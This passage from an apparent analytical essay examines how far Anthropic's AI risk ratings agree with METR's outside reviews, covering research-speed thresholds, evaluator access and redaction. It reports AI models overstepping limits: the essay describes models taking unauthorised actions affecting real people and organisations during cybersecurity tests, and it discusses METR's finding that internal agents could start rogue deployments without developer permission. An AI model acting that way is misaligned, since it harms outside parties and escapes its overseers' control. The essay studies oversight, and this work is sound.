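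The next test of automated research, on Mythos 5, had a different weakness, which was that its tasks weren't hard enough to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, and it solved some that no public model METR had tested before could solve. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Anthropic described the results as consistent with its view that Mythos 5 remained well below its human engineers. The results were consistent with that view, but without an upper limit they were only weak support for it.

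Surveys find a gap between safety researchers and other groups, but the published ratings show no similar gap between safety researchers at Anthropic and those at METR. This counts against the strong distance claim, which predicts that company safety staff would resemble their product colleagues. Anthropic and METR disagree more about how much the evidence proves and whether a model has crossed a particular threshold.

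### Whether AI progress had doubled in speed

The clearest disagreement was over a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's policy sets two conditions. AI capabilities must be advancing at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, or Anthropic must expect them to. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

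In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reported that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

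METR then made its own estimate, using Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks. It estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

These figures could support either side. If the uncertainty in the 1.9 estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above two. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Someone who thinks AI must double progress by itself would say Anthropic hadn't crossed the threshold, but someone who thinks total progress must double, with AI as the main cause, could reasonably say it had.

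Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had no part in the assessment, thought that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. In its stock-market filing that week, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A few days later, Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not triggered it, although he tentatively agreed that the model's misalignment risk was low.

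The outsiders were more alarmed in this dispute, as the incentive explanation predicts. But disagreement is also more likely when an estimate is close to a threshold, because a small difference in method can change the conclusion. The contrast between Anthropic's public and private wording is better evidence of an incentive, and it suggests that the incentive affected what the company said more than what it believed.

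The dispute also shows that someone can accept a low rating for current models and still be very worried. Cotra estimated that AI would need to make researchers about ten times as productive to double overall progress, partly because research also depends on computing power for experiments. But she also called METR's findings the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years, and wrote that a naive extrapolation led to superintelligence within a year.

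### OpenAI and Google

The nearest equivalent for OpenAI and Google is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers the AI agents that both companies, along with Anthropic and Meta, used internally. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the "means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments, in which AI agents operate without their developer's permission. METR did not think the agents could make these deployments very hard to stop, but it expected that to change within months.

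This was a single verdict on four companies, so it doesn't show which company's own judgement is closest to METR's. In the Opus 4.6 review, METR agreed that persistent rogue deployments of that model added little to the risk of catastrophe. The two findings are compatible because a rogue deployment can be possible without being large or lasting enough to cause a catastrophe.

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to a list of questions made METR more confident that the test results weren't misleading. METR used a similar list with Anthropic that year and tried to check the company's answers by interviewing staff who hadn't seen them. It had interviewed only one employee by the time it published its review.

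### What METR needs from Anthropic

Agreement between a developer and an outside evaluator is weaker evidence when the developer chooses the evaluator and controls what the evaluator sees. A company can invite an evaluator whose views it already knows, and an evaluator that loses access can no longer do its job. METR was unpaid for its evaluations of Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 and its study of research speed, but future access is valuable to it. A developer can also control who speaks to an evaluator, as OpenAI showed when it dismissed Tomek Korbak in a dispute over his contact with METR.

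METR's access to information from Anthropic has varied. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information Anthropic supplied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's internal report. METR staff had far more access when they studied the speed of research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

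| METR's work | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot review, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal documents and answers from staff | Checked it before publication and changed nothing |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage review, March 2026 | Unredacted report and answers to more than two dozen questions | Could veto or redact it. METR reworded one minor point |
| Mythos 5.1 evaluation, September 2026 | Ten working days with the model, 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and one interview | Could edit it |
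| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Internal report only | Could veto or redact it. METR made minor changes |
| Study of research speed, November 2026 | Eleven weeks, about 15 interviews and internal data | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic cited METR's findings in the September evaluation as consistent with its own low rating for automated research. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the findings relied mostly on information from Anthropic, and any error in that information would probably have affected both assessments.

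Readers can't check some of METR's reasons. In the Opus 4.6 sabotage review, METR dropped three objections after Anthropic answered them privately. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk but not most of the evidence that persuaded it. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a sensible safety reason as well as a commercial one, but it means the public has to rely on METR's judgement.

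Developers and outside evaluators can agree on a risk rating while both lack relevant evidence. METR's confidence in its low rating for Opus 4.6 depended partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. Anthropic later disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that an early version of the model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems during a test that January. Neither METR nor Anthropic appears to have known about this when they agreed on the rating. The incident did not happen in public use and might not have changed the rating, but a reviewer would want to know about it.

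Ratings in words can also hide a large difference in estimates. A company that means one chance in 10,000 and a reviewer who means one in 100 could both write "low". Two estimates that differ eightfold, as those of AI experts and superforecasters did in the 2022 forecasting tournament, could easily get the same rating. METR also read Anthropic's verdict before giving its own, which may have made the two more similar. In a better test, each side would give a probability before seeing the other's.

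### Reasons to trust the agreement

The agreement may still be mostly real, because whether Opus 4 could sabotage a research project is a much narrower question than the one about extinction. Answering it doesn't require a forecast of superintelligence or the politics of the 2040s. Both sides can test the model, and if one misunderstands an experiment, the other can explain it. Rosenberg's sceptics and concerned experts had no such evidence to settle their disagreement about the rest of the century.

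METR has also criticised Anthropic in public, which suggests that it cares about more than keeping its access. Anthropic could have vetoed several of the reviews, but it let METR announce that the two Opus 4.6 reviews were under way, so blocking either one would have been easy to notice. METR (2026) published two versions of each of these reviews, one written before Anthropic revised its report and one updated afterwards, and told readers to refer to the earlier version. Readers can therefore see which objections METR dropped because Anthropic had changed its report.

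New evidence has also made METR more concerned. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration before it studied Anthropic's data. If access had mainly made METR more sympathetic to the company, a more reassuring result would have been more likely.

Developers do not always choose the most favourable rating available. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" after its models misbehaved in cybersecurity tests. Webull reported that the company thought its existing arguments would probably still support "very low", but chose the more cautious rating because it had become less certain. One of those incidents came to light through the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic accepted in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that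 Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the institute's 43 test runs.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A configuration error had connected the models to the open internet, although their instructions described a simulation without internet access.

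Outside review can lead a developer to discover incidents itself. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases of unauthorised access and found three. While gathering material to send to METR, it came across transcripts that the search had missed, and only then, in August, did it discover a January incident with Opus 4.6.
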